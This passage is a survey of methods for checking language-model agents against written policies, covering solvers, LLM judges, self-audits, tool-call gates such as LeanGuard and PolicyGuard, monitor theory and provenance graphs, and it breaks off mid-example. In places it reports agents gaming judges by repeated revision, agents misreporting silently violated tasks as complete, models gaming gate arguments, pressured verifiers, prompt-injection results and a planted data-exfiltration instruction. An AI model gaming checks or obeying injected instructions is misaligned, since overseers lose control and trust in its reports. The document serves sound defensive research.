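| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The input check took less than 20 milliseconds on average, while the statement check took 16.6 seconds per chapter, mostly to compute the embeddings.

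Output is harder to check than input because its content isn't known in advance. A program can test the input against a fixed list of conditions, but in the output it first has to find the claims and then recognize them however they are worded. A false statement can also differ from a true one by a single word, as in "you can cancel this ticket" and "you can't cancel this ticket."

Missing statements are even harder to detect, because there is no sentence to examine. The program has to infer an omission when it finds no good match for something in the source. This probably explains why the system caught only 65% of missing statements, compared with 90% of missing dates, numbers and identifiers.

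The 100% and 72% figures are not directly comparable because the input check mostly tests whether something is present, while the output check tests whether the source supports a statement. The output check is also not designed to enforce domain rules. At an airline, it could catch an invented booking time but might miss a wrong conclusion drawn from the correct time.

Sigloch and Benzmüller planted the errors themselves by changing values and inserting plausible false statements into text from real reports. A model's own errors may be easier or harder to find. They ran 100 tests per component and included correct statements as controls, but they don't report how often the system blocked correct statements, so a stricter setting might have caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. The system covers one field and one expert, and uses a small model with 8 billion parameters.

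They also timed the expert on three reports with the system and three without it. Total working time fell by 30%, although the final review took twice as long. With so few reports, the size of the saving is uncertain, but it's plausible that checking a model's draft takes longer than checking one's own.

### Language models as judges

An operator can avoid formal rules by giving a second language model the policy, the question and the answer, and asking whether the answer is correct. This check covers everything in the policy, including conditions that nobody has managed to formalize, such as whether an explanation is misleading. But the second model can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it checks.

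An and colleagues compared their system with several alternatives on the same 1,689 decisions. LINC is an earlier research system that also translates text into logic, and SelfCheckGPT looks for disagreement between several answers that a model generates. "Caught" in this table means that the checker did not approve the answer:

| Checker | Faulty answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Approved answers that were correct |
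|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 99.8% | 93.4% | 98.7% |
| AWS's system, three translations | 98.2% | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| AWS's system, one translation | 95.2% | 72.0% | 92.2% |
| Three model judges, all agreeing | 94.6% | 67.6% | 92.4% |
| One Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge with extended thinking | 91.2% | 45.0% | 92.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 78.9% | 13.7% | 89.2% |

The formal systems caught the most faulty answers but also rejected the most correct ones. LINC could not formalize the text in 696 of the 1,689 runs. The single judge that reasoned first approved almost four times as many correct answers as AWS's system. Its approvals were wrong 7.3% of the time, compared with 5.6% for AWS's system, but this difference could be due to chance.

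An and colleagues set a minimum soundness of 99%, which the judges missed. But whether a checker reaches it depends on the share of faulty answers. If 5% of answers were faulty instead of a third, the same error rates would give the reasoning judge a soundness of about 99.6%. The judges also had to give their verdict before their explanation, which may have made those without extended thinking perform worse. The comparison didn't include a panel of reasoning judges that must all agree, which might have been the strongest rival.

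Formal checking has a clearer advantage when a rule involves several interacting calculations. In one example, a park charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, which cuts the discount to 25%, and a 10% tax applies to what they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot about a low-season visit, and it answers that this isn't enough.

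Without credits, the visit costs $35.75, so the answer looks right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved it, reasoning that credits would not help because of the smaller discount. The solver found a cheaper option that uses credits. With the 25% discount and the fee, admission is $38.125. The visitor buys $15 of credit for $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. These are older models, and current ones might well find this solution, but a solver considers every combination the rules allow.

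Judges also performed poorly when an agent revised its answers until they passed. In a test with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as both reviser and judge, the share of approved answers rose from 42.0% to 99.8% after up to ten rounds. The judge approved all 14 answers to questions that the documents don't answer. When three judges had to agree, they approved nine of the 14, and AWS's system approved one. Repeated revision can select for answers that satisfy the judge, whether or not they are correct, which is another reason to limit the number of attempts.

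*Position* (2026) argues that a learned judge makes any guarantee probabilistic, and that even strong judges approve too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1%. It treats a language model that translates text for a sound solver differently, because the solver still certifies the result. But the solver certifies only the formula, which may not match the original sentence. AWS's system also uses a sound solver, and it still approved ten faulty answers.

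The two methods can also work together. In the earlier version of the test, Bayless and colleagues gave three judges the extracted formal rules instead of the policy document. The judges then approved 18 faulty answers, down from 26, but also approved only 259 correct ones, down from 304. An airline could use the solver for statements about eligibility and a judge for everything else, including messages that imply a refund without stating one. The judge should be able to overrule the solver's approvals but not its refutations.

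### Models that audit their own answers

A model can also review its own draft without a separate judge. But it may introduce a new mistake while fixing another, which is more likely when an answer has to meet many requirements.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *ContextGuard*, released in May, to avoid this. After writing a draft, the model sorts its own judgments into four lists:

- requirements it has met
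- facts it has confirmed
- information it may have missed
- content that may be wrong

It then revises only what the last two lists identify, with instructions to preserve everything on the first two. Depending on the task type, it also checks particular risks, such as exceptions to rules or the order of steps in a procedure. If the revision differs too much from the draft in length or structure, the software keeps the draft instead.

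They tested this on CL-Bench, a set of tasks that depend on information in the prompt, such as rulebooks. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer succeeds only if it meets all of them. The small model Qwen3.5-4B originally succeeded on 9.64% of tasks. Nearly half of its failed answers missed at most three requirements, which suggests that targeted corrections could help.

With the audit, the smaller model's success rate rose to 13.85%, and the larger Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 10.43% to 15.80%. Ordinary self-revision helped the smaller model much less. These are useful gains for a method that requires no formal rules or additional training, but about 86% of the smaller model's answers still failed at least one requirement. Many of the requirements concern format or style, so this figure doesn't measure how often answers broke domain rules.

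Another language model scored the answers. When it rescored them, its verdicts matched on about 92% of individual requirements. On a sample, its verdicts matched those of the benchmark's original scoring method more than 90% of the time. Occasional scoring errors are therefore likely, though they would affect the results both with and without the audit.

Self-auditing is weakest when the model is confidently wrong. If it misreads the cancellation rule and concludes that the 30-hour ticket qualifies, it may list "the customer may cancel" among the requirements it has met. The revision step would then preserve the false statement, whereas a solver with the booking record would refute it.

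## Checking tool calls before they run

A model writes a tool call as a function name with labelled arguments, so checking it doesn't require the translation step that makes free text hard to check. To cancel the 30-hour booking, the model writes `cancel_reservation` and a booking number. A program can read both exactly and look up the booking time, the insurance and the flight's status in the airline's database. Ordinary code can therefore enforce many of the rules that are hard to apply to prose with a solver. Rules that depend on what the customer said or on the order of events are harder to enforce.

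### A gate on the cancellation tool

A gate is a function of three inputs:

gate(tool, arguments, state) → allow or reject

The state is what the database contains at that moment. This gate covers basic economy tickets:

```
def gate(tool, args, state):
    if tool != "cancel_reservation":
        return "allow"
    b = state.booking(args["reservation_id"])
    if b.flown:
        return "reject: part of the booking has been flown"
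    if b.age_minutes <= 1440 or b.airline_cancelled:
        return "allow"
    if b.insured:
        return "reject: a person must check the reason"
    return "reject: no permitted ground for cancelling"
```

The 30-hour booking is unflown but meets none of the grounds for cancelling, so the gate reaches the last line and rejects the call before the airline's API receives it. The agent gets the reason in place of the tool's result and can then explain the rule to the customer.

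This gate can't check every case. Whether insurance covers a cancellation depends on the customer's reason, which is in the conversation but not in the database, so the gate sends those cases to a person. The airline could add a "reason" argument to the tool, but the model would fill it in and might enter whatever reason gets the call through the gate.

A gate should not rely on the agent's own statements. Yu and colleagues built a gate that takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the agent writes that the customer has approved a cancellation, the gate doesn't count this as approval. Each confirmation works only once, so the agent has to ask again if a call fails. In an airline system, a customer's message can show that they agreed to something, but it shouldn't count as evidence of when they bought the ticket.

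### Violations that raise no error

When an API carries out any well-formed call, a cancellation that policy forbids looks the same as a permitted one. No tool returns an error, and the agent may report that it has completed the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) calls this a silent policy violation and studies it on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, mainly with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

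In 78% of the model's failures, the database ended in the wrong state even though no tool had returned an error. Not all of these were violations, because the database is also wrong if the agent leaves out a change it should have made. Still, retrying is a weak remedy for these failures because the operator has no signal that anything went wrong.

Reddy and colleagues then added four gates written in ordinary code. They ran each of the 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks the agent completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. When they repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost the same gain.

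Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call. Success on these rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. Overall, the gates reduced the number of failed runs from 176 to 145.

In one task, the simulated customer lies about the booking time to get a forbidden cancellation. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. The lie can mislead the model, but the gate reads the booking time from the database.

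The gates also helped a newer model, GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They rejected calls in 43 of its 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates also hurt GPT-5.2's performance on three of the tasks where they rejected calls.

A gate prevents a forbidden action but doesn't ensure that the agent finds a permitted one. In another task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts. The rejection message may also explain part of the improvement, because it tells the agent which rule it has broken. Reddy and colleagues didn't compare their messages with uninformative ones, or the gates with a more forceful prompt. They also tested the gates on the same policy and tasks they had written them for, and the second experiment used new runs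 of the same tasks.

### Checking the gates themselves

Code gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the rejection as correct if that solution also avoids the call. A gate's precision is the share of its rejections that were correct. They checked five gates, one of which (the basic economy gate) was not among the four in the main experiment:

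| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy rules | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Number of passengers must not change | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The cancellation gate produced most of the gain. Removing it from the set of five lowered success by two percentage points, while removing any of the others raised success by three to six points. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections, and the agent had no way to make a legitimate change that the gate had rejected.

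Precision does not count the violations a gate misses. It is also slightly inflated, because the reference solution includes only the calls a task needs, so wrongly rejecting a permitted but unnecessary call still counts as correct. An operator would need to test a new gate on both forbidden and permitted calls, and could first record its decisions without enforcing them.

The operator must also decide what happens when a gate crashes. The software that Reddy and colleagues used lets the call through, so that programming errors don't block legitimate requests. This suits a gate on low-value changes, but an airline would probably prefer to block a cancellation it can't check.

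### Building the rules into the tools

A gate adds little if the tool already enforces the rule. In the retail version of τ²-bench, the tool for cancelling an order checks that the order is still pending and returns an error if it isn't. Reddy and colleagues added a gate there and ran eight tasks. The agent succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 40 without the gate, a difference that could be due to chance. A bug in the gate also blocked some corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. In a second test, on a benchmark whose tools mostly report bad calls, a gate rejected no calls in 200 cases.

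An airline that controls its own API should therefore consider enforcing the 24-hour rule there, so that it applies to every program that uses the API, including those that don't pass through the agent's gate. A separate gate is more useful when another company runs the API, or when the rule applies to agents but not to human staff.

An ontology can supply the rules for such tools. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (February 2026), Zhou, Butler and colleagues built a system that extracts chemical procedures from research papers and stores them in a knowledge graph. A language model reads the ontology and writes Python functions that check each new entry before adding it. Another model then reads the papers and can change the graph only by calling these functions.

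In one example, a paper describes heating a mixture at 120 C. The model calls the function for recording a temperature with the value 120 and the unit "C". The ontology doesn't allow that unit, so the function rejects the entry and returns the permitted values, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The model tries again with "degree Celsius", and the function adds the temperature to the graph.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers, with GPT-4o making the entries. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system extracts. The overall score was 0.826. When they switched off the validation, the score for procedure steps, the largest category, fell from 0.843 to 0.572, and the system left out more of the information that a complete step requires. Scores for the other three categories hardly changed.

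The experiment switched off validation by disabling the code that both checks entries and returns the error messages. It therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from rejecting bad entries and how much from explaining what was wrong with them.

Even with validation, about 17% of the recorded step details didn't match those people had extracted from the papers. The function can reject an unknown unit, but it would accept 210 degrees Celsius in place of 120. Likewise, a cancellation tool built from an ontology could reject a request to cancel an ineligible booking, but not a request to cancel the wrong eligible one. In chemical extraction, unlike customer service, nobody is asking for a forbidden change, and the main difficulty is recording information completely.

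### Rules about earlier events

Some rules depend on what happened before the call. The simplest is that an agent must verify a customer's identity before changing anything. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares two ways of enforcing this rule, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One agent followed a fixed series of phases that each allowed different actions. It made 4.4% of its changes before verification and completed 20.0% of tasks, compared with 4.3% and 46.2% without any enforcement. The other agent had a gate that checked for successful verification before every change. None of its 467 changes came before verification, and it completed 49.0% of tasks. The phases didn't prevent early changes because they depended on working out what stage the conversation had reached, while the gate tested each call directly.

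Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (November 2026), in *LEANGUARD*, offer a more general language for such rules. They wrote their gate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. A policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions:

allow = at least one permit holds AND every requirement that applies holds AND no prohibition applies AND no check fails for lack of evidence

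For the 30-hour booking, a permit covers the cancellation tool, but the call doesn't meet the requirement for a valid ground, so LeanGuard denies it. As in Cedar, LeanGuard denies any call without a permit, and a permit can't override an unmet requirement.

Rules can refer to earlier events through three operators:

- **PREVIOUS:** a condition held at the preceding relevant event.
- **ONCE:** a matching event happened at some earlier time.
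- **SINCE:** a condition has held continuously since an earlier event.

Each operator can be limited to a period of time and to events about the same customer, conversation or booking. If the agent looks up booking A and then tries to cancel booking B, it violates a rule that it must ONCE have read the booking, because it read a different one. Similarly, a customer's confirmation covers one exact action and works only once.

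LeanGuard also records a call before the tool runs. If a refund request times out, it may be unclear whether the payment went through. LeanGuard uses the record to stop the agent from sending the refund again while the outcome is unknown.

LeanGuard also denies a tool call when evidence is missing. It treats a missing flight history as an error, because counting the booking as unflown would wrongly take the lack of a record as proof that no flight was taken.

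Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard allows only calls that satisfy the formal policy, and that the tool runs only after LeanGuard has allowed the call. This guarantees that the agent can't take a forbidden action only if the software reports the database correctly and every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard. If the record contained the wrong booking time, LeanGuard could allow a forbidden cancellation and the theorem would still hold.

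The theorem also doesn't show that the formal policy matches the written one. An AI tool drafted the 45 rules for τ²-bench, and people then corrected them. The theorem doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent either. In the experiments, a separate language model simulated a confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations.

### What LeanGuard prevented

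Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks. Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids. This count is a minimum because a later replay of the runs could not check whether customers had consented. With LeanGuard, the agents carried out no forbidden calls, which follows from the design because the same rules decide which calls may run and which count as forbidden.

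A language model that judged the agents' calls against the full written policy found a smaller improvement. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without a guard and 5.6% with one. The agents in the 5.6% group received only a bare denial, a message that the call had not run. In another set of runs, LeanGuard gave feedback, meaning the rule that the call had broken and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm":

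| | No guard | Bare denial | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls carried out | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | none | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out correctly | none | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Some of the judge's remaining objections are mistakes. In the runs with feedback, it flagged 97 calls, all of which LeanGuard had allowed. In 38 of them, the judge disputed the customer's consent, although LeanGuard had a confirmation on record. Another 22 depended on facts the judge couldn't see, such as whether a customer was abroad. But 34 concerned behavior that the formal policy had no rule for, such as transferring a customer to a person too early. The judge was also one of the five models under test, so its figures are only approximate. Still, the gap between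 zero and 5.6% is a warning that an agent can follow every formal rule and breach the written policy.

### What the agent does after a denial

When denials came with feedback, agents repeated blocked calls less often and more often met the missing requirement before trying again. Four of the five models completed more tasks with feedback than with a bare denial. The largest model completed fewer, but this was probably chance, because in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare denials, it received no denials in the feedback run.

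Even with feedback, agents later carried out only 9.1% of the denied actions. This low figure is not necessarily bad, because some actions should never happen. Of the 1,613 calls that broke a rule in the two guarded sets of runs, 153 were for actions the policy never allows, and 191 repeated something the agent had already done. The forbidden cancellation is of the first kind, so the agent should refuse the customer's request.

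Other denied calls need only a different argument. For these, Sankar and colleagues tested a third response, in which Lean searches for a corrected call and proves that the policy allows it. Lean tries up to 32 changes that should preserve what the user wanted. For example, if the agent tries to refund a returned item to a payment method that the policy doesn't allow, Lean can change the call to use the original payment method.

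Of the 252 denials caused by argument values, Lean repaired 88 (35%), typically in two milliseconds. Most of these repairs changed the payment method for a refund. The proof shows only that the policy allows the new call in that situation, so the customer might still object to it. LeanGuard would therefore check the repaired call again and apply any requirement for confirmation.

These repairs came from replaying the conversations afterwards, so the agents never received them. In 22 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself, and it completed the task in 16 of those. It completed the task in seven of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were often useful, but the agents that found the correction may also have been doing better in general. A live test would have to measure how often customers accept the repaired calls.

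### When a gate blocks almost every change

A gate's effect on ordinary work depends heavily on what the agents are permitted to do. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a platform for attacking agents in fields such as travel, finance and medicine. In this test, the agents were permitted to read customers' records and public data but not to change anything, and their success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

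Most of the loss came from tasks that require a change, such as making a booking or placing a trade. In the medical tasks, the gate blocked patient registration, which accounted for about half of the tasks lost. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, success was 75.1% without the guard and 75.3% with it. The overall drop therefore comes more from withholding permissions than from checking calls.

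The success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions, fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks and from 22.3% to 3.8% for indirect ones. For attacks that needed a harmful reply but no tool call, the rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2%.

### Verifiers that read the conversation

Some conditions are hard to test in code because they depend on what people said. *PolicyGuard* (not the contract checker of the same name mentioned earlier) uses a language model to check each call that would change the database. The paper divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them depend on the conversation or on information from an earlier lookup.

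Code can check more than the other 14. By the paper's own labels, ten of the 29 depend only on a lookup, which a gate with database access can perform. The remaining 19 requirements, such as obtaining the customer's confirmation or asking whether they want insurance, depend on the conversation. The cancellation rule is among them because of its insurance condition, although the 30-hour booking can be decided without it.

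When the agent proposes a change, the verifier receives the call, the conversation, the written policy and a checklist for that tool, which another language model generated from the policy. The verifier marks each item as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's answer about insurance. It is instructed to take facts from tool results, not from the customer's claims.

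In the main test, the verifier was the same model as the agent. The figures show the share of the 50 airline tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts. ToolGuard, the earlier system mentioned at the start, uses checks written in code:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

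ToolGuard made two of the agents less reliable because it blocked too many legitimate changes. It rejected 71% to 79% of the changes the three agents attempted. This reflects the quality of those particular checks more than a problem with checks written in code in general, since the cancellation gate Reddy and colleagues wrote made no false blocks in their audit.

PolicyGuard's results depended on the verifier seeing the conversation. In a version without the checklist, GPT 5.4 completed 26% of the runs that required a change. When the researchers also hid the conversation from the verifier, GPT 5.4 completed none of 104. A separate verifier also did better than asking the agent to review its own call with the same policy and checklist, which raised GPT 5.4's score only from 46% to 50%.

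With PolicyGuard, all three agents succeeded in every attempt at the 24 tasks that require a refusal, although the verifier approved two invalid calls in these tasks. It accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference in one call, and a flight that didn't exist in the other. The airline's tools rejected both calls, so neither changed the database. A program could have checked the balance and the flight number exactly.

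The verifier also blocked calls it should have allowed. In one Gemini task, the customer confirmed the changes and the payment and asked the agent to go ahead, but the verifier blocked the call because the customer had not answered with just the word "yes". Gemini completed this task in all four attempts without PolicyGuard, but only once with PolicyGuard.

Persistent customers can also influence a model-based verifier. When simulated customers claimed that a supervisor had already approved their request, the share of refusal tasks that GPT 5.4 passed in all four attempts fell from 100% to 87.5%, which was still better than the 75% without a guard. The verifier also increased the average GPT 5.4 task time from 32 to 45 seconds.

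### Guiding the whole procedure

A check that runs on each database change can come too late if the policy prescribes a sequence of steps. In telecom support, for example, an agent may have to diagnose a phone problem, ask the customer to change a setting and confirm that the change worked. The agent may never change the database during this process, in which case the check doesn't run.

Kang and colleagues, who also developed PolicyGuard, designed PolicyGuide for these cases. A language model first turns the policy into a graph of steps and decisions. After each customer message, a verifier finds the agent's position in the graph and identifies the first unfinished step. The software then adds an instruction about that step to the agent's context. Separate code stores the position, so the agent doesn't have to track it over a long conversation.

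These are the shares of tasks that GPT 5.4 completed in all four attempts:

| | Airline | Airline refusals only | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0% | 75.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 100% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 91.7% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The average across the three fields rose from 42% without a guard to 62% with PolicyGuide, mostly because of gains in telecom. Kang and colleagues classify 27 of the 50 telecom requirements as depending on the order of steps, compared with 2 of 43 for airline and 1 of 28 for retail. PolicyGuide's small leads over PolicyGuard in airline and retail could be due to chance, and PolicyGuard did slightly better on airline refusals.

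An agent can skip a required step and still reach the correct final state, so two of the researchers also wrote rules for the order of events in telecom conversations. A run counted as a success only if it had the right outcome and followed every applicable rule. By this measure, the agent succeeded in 17.5% of 160 runs without a guard, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide.

Putting the graph in the agent's prompt raised the share of 40 telecom tasks completed in all four attempts from 25.0% to 32.5%, compared with 67.5% for the full system. On 40 retail tasks, adding the graph to the prompt lowered the share from 57.5% to 35.0%. A verifier that used the written policy instead of the graph reached 35.0% in telecom, so the agent needed both the explicit steps and something outside it to track them.

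PolicyGuide made conversations take about five and a half times as long, and its verifier cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task. The agent can also ignore its instructions. After each customer message, PolicyGuide blocks only the first database change that the graph doesn't authorize. If the agent disregards the explanation and immediately repeats a forbidden cancellation, the call goes through. An airline could use PolicyGuide to help an agent follow a long procedure, but it would still need a separate check on every attempt to cancel.

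## What each side can guarantee that the other cannot

A gate can stop the 30-hour cancellation because the tool call and the booking record show that it breaks the rule. Other rules limit what may influence a decision, as when a lender forbids its agent to let an applicant's religion affect a loan decision. A rejection can satisfy every other lending rule and still have happened only because of the applicant's religion. Finding out requires knowing what the agent would have decided about the same person with a different religion, and no single output contains that information. For rules like this, an input constraint can provide a guarantee that an output check can't.

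### Two loan applications

Suppose the lender's policy requires the agent to reject anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 45% of income and to approve anyone at 35% or less. Between those limits, the agent uses its judgment. Two applicants with the same credit history each earn $5,000 a month and pay $2,000 of it toward debts, so both are at 40%. Their applications are identical except that one mentions volunteering at a church and the other at a mosque.

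The agent approves the church volunteer because "a good payment record outweighs the debt". It rejects the mosque volunteer because "40% leaves too little room for emergencies". A validator can recalculate the 40% and confirm that the policy allows either decision at that level, so it passes both. The validator would have caught a breach of the 45% limit from one decision, but the only evidence of unequal treatment here is the difference between the two decisions.

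Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found a real effect of this kind, though in the opposite direction. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in the applicant's religion. The model approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version but decided that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. It did not mention religion as a reason in either version. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of responses cited religion, so a validator that reads the agent's reasons would usually miss the effect. A language model wrote the altered versions, which may sometimes have differed in more than religion.

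### Withholding the attribute

The lender can delete every mention of religion before the model receives the application. The two applications then produce the same context c, so p(y | c) is the same for both, and religion can't affect the decision. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, but it does require that the software find every mention and that the agent have no other way to get the information, such as a search tool or an earlier conversation.

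Some differences between real applicants, such as their names, are proxies, meaning they correlate with the protected attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B approved applicants with minority-sounding names 2.2 percentage points more often.

A proxy can produce a large gap in approval rates between religious groups even if the model is never given anyone's religion. Suppose 80% of one group's borderline applicants live in ZIP code A and 20% in ZIP code B, and the reverse is true of another group. If the agent approves 60% of borderline applicants from A and 80% from B, it approves 64% of those in the first group (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80%) and 76% of those in the second.

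The lender can delete the ZIP code too, but income and occupation may also correlate with religion, and it can't assess a loan without them. Someone has to choose which information may influence the decision, and the law on this can change. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its rule on credit discrimination, effective 21 July 2026. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disadvantaged a protected group. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

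### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a program can enforce if it watches another program run and stops it before a forbidden step. A gate on tool calls is a monitor of this kind. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
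- Nothing that happens later in a run can repair a violation.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. For example, "Never cancel an ineligible booking" is a safety property because the violation is complete as soon as the cancellation call runs.

A safety property can also involve several steps. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending a message after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state called "no file read", where it allows everything, and switches to "file read" when the program first reads a file. From then on, it stops the program if it attempts to send a message. A lender could use the same rule to stop an agent from emailing anyone after it opens a credit file.

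Checking other safety properties requires a running total. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which it could share individual details but not more than a certain amount overall. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the user's purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 control runs.

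The monitor must also be able to prevent the violation. A rule that customers must receive an answer within 30 days is a safety property, since a missed deadline can't be undone. But a monitor can't enforce it by halting the agent, because the deadline will still pass.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every customer who pays eventually receiving the service. However long a customer has waited, the service could still arrive, so the rule is never definitely broken at any particular step. Schneider describes a monitor that prevents a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can satisfy this monitor by doing nothing.

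This limits what an output check can do about duties to act or disclose. Suppose the lender must tell rejected applicants why it rejected them. A program can block any rejection letter that gives no reasons. But the applicant still gets no reasons if the program blocks the letter, or if the agent never writes one and the program has nothing to check.

Many of the gates described earlier return an error message to the agent, which often leads to a better second attempt. But Schneider notes that notifying a program instead of stopping it doesn't enlarge the set of rules a monitor can enforce. To guarantee the disclosure, other software has to make it. For example, a program could add a fixed notice to every rejection and pass a case to a person if no letter has gone out after 20 days.

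### Rules that compare runs

The rule about religion fails the first of Schneider's conditions because it doesn't judge each run by itself. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory for such rules. An ordinary property classifies single runs as allowed or forbidden, while a hyperproperty classifies whole systems, each represented by the set of all the runs it can produce. For example, a rule might require the average response time over all runs to stay below one second. Whether a three-second response is acceptable then depends on how long the others took.

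Noninterference is the hyperproperty that matters for the lender. It requires that protected information have no effect on what a particular observer can see. Let permitted(t) stand for the information in run t that may influence the decision, such as income and debts. A simple version of the rule is that, for any two runs t and u,

if permitted(t) = permitted(u), then decision(t) = decision(u)

The two loan applicants have the same permitted information but receive different decisions, so together their runs violate the rule. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of rule 2-safety, because two runs are enough to show a violation.

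Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor can't enforce such a rule by looking at one run at a time. If a system has only one run, t and u are the same run, and a run always agrees with itself, so every run complies when considered alone. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore can't catch any violations, however capable the model behind it is. Any monitor that catches some violations must also block some compliant runs.

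They demonstrated this with a scheduling assistant that may reveal when someone is free but not why they are busy. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where the same slot is a confidential interview. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged the individual steps in 30 tests each. Eight approved every step, and the ninth blocked a step in three tests. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17. The researchers supplied the matching pairs, so the models didn't have to find a second run to compare.

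A lender can create such pairs by running each test application twice with only the religion changed. But a language model can give different answers to identical applications, so one differing pair proves little. If the two decisions differ in a tenth of pairs, the lender needs roughly 570 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.7 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Pandey and colleagues also show that no finite number of samples can settle the question with certainty for every agent that behaves randomly.

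The comparison must also distinguish leaks from mere differences in wording. When Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task, their software first reported a leak because the agent's wording differed between the two conditions, even though it had offered the same slots in both. After correcting this, they found no leaks in 80 runs.

Another option is to compare real cases as they arrive. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta et al., 2025) proposes a monitor that remembers past decisions and raises an alarm when two similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs. This extends an output check across many customers. The lender still has to define "similar", and the alarm may come after the first applicant has been rejected.

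These comparisons should cover the whole system, because an output check can create a difference between groups. Suppose the agent approves 70% of applicants from each of two religious groups, but the output check handles unfamiliar names badly. If the check wrongly blocks 2% of approvals in one group and 10% in the other, the final approval rates are 68.6% and 63%.

### Provenance tracking

Provenance tracking connects the two sides by recording which inputs may have influenced an action and passing that record to the gate. *SPA* (2026) describes confidentiality labels, which track how sensitive information is, and integrity labels, which track how trustworthy it is. With these labels, a gate can stop private data from going to outsiders or a stranger's email from triggering a payment.

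In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues describe FORGE, which keeps the record as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow leads from each event to any later event that may depend on it. In their main example, the graph grows as follows:

1. A user asks the agent to summarize an outside company's document and email the summary.
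2. The agent reads the document, which contains a planted instruction to send out internal data. FORGE labels this result as untrusted.
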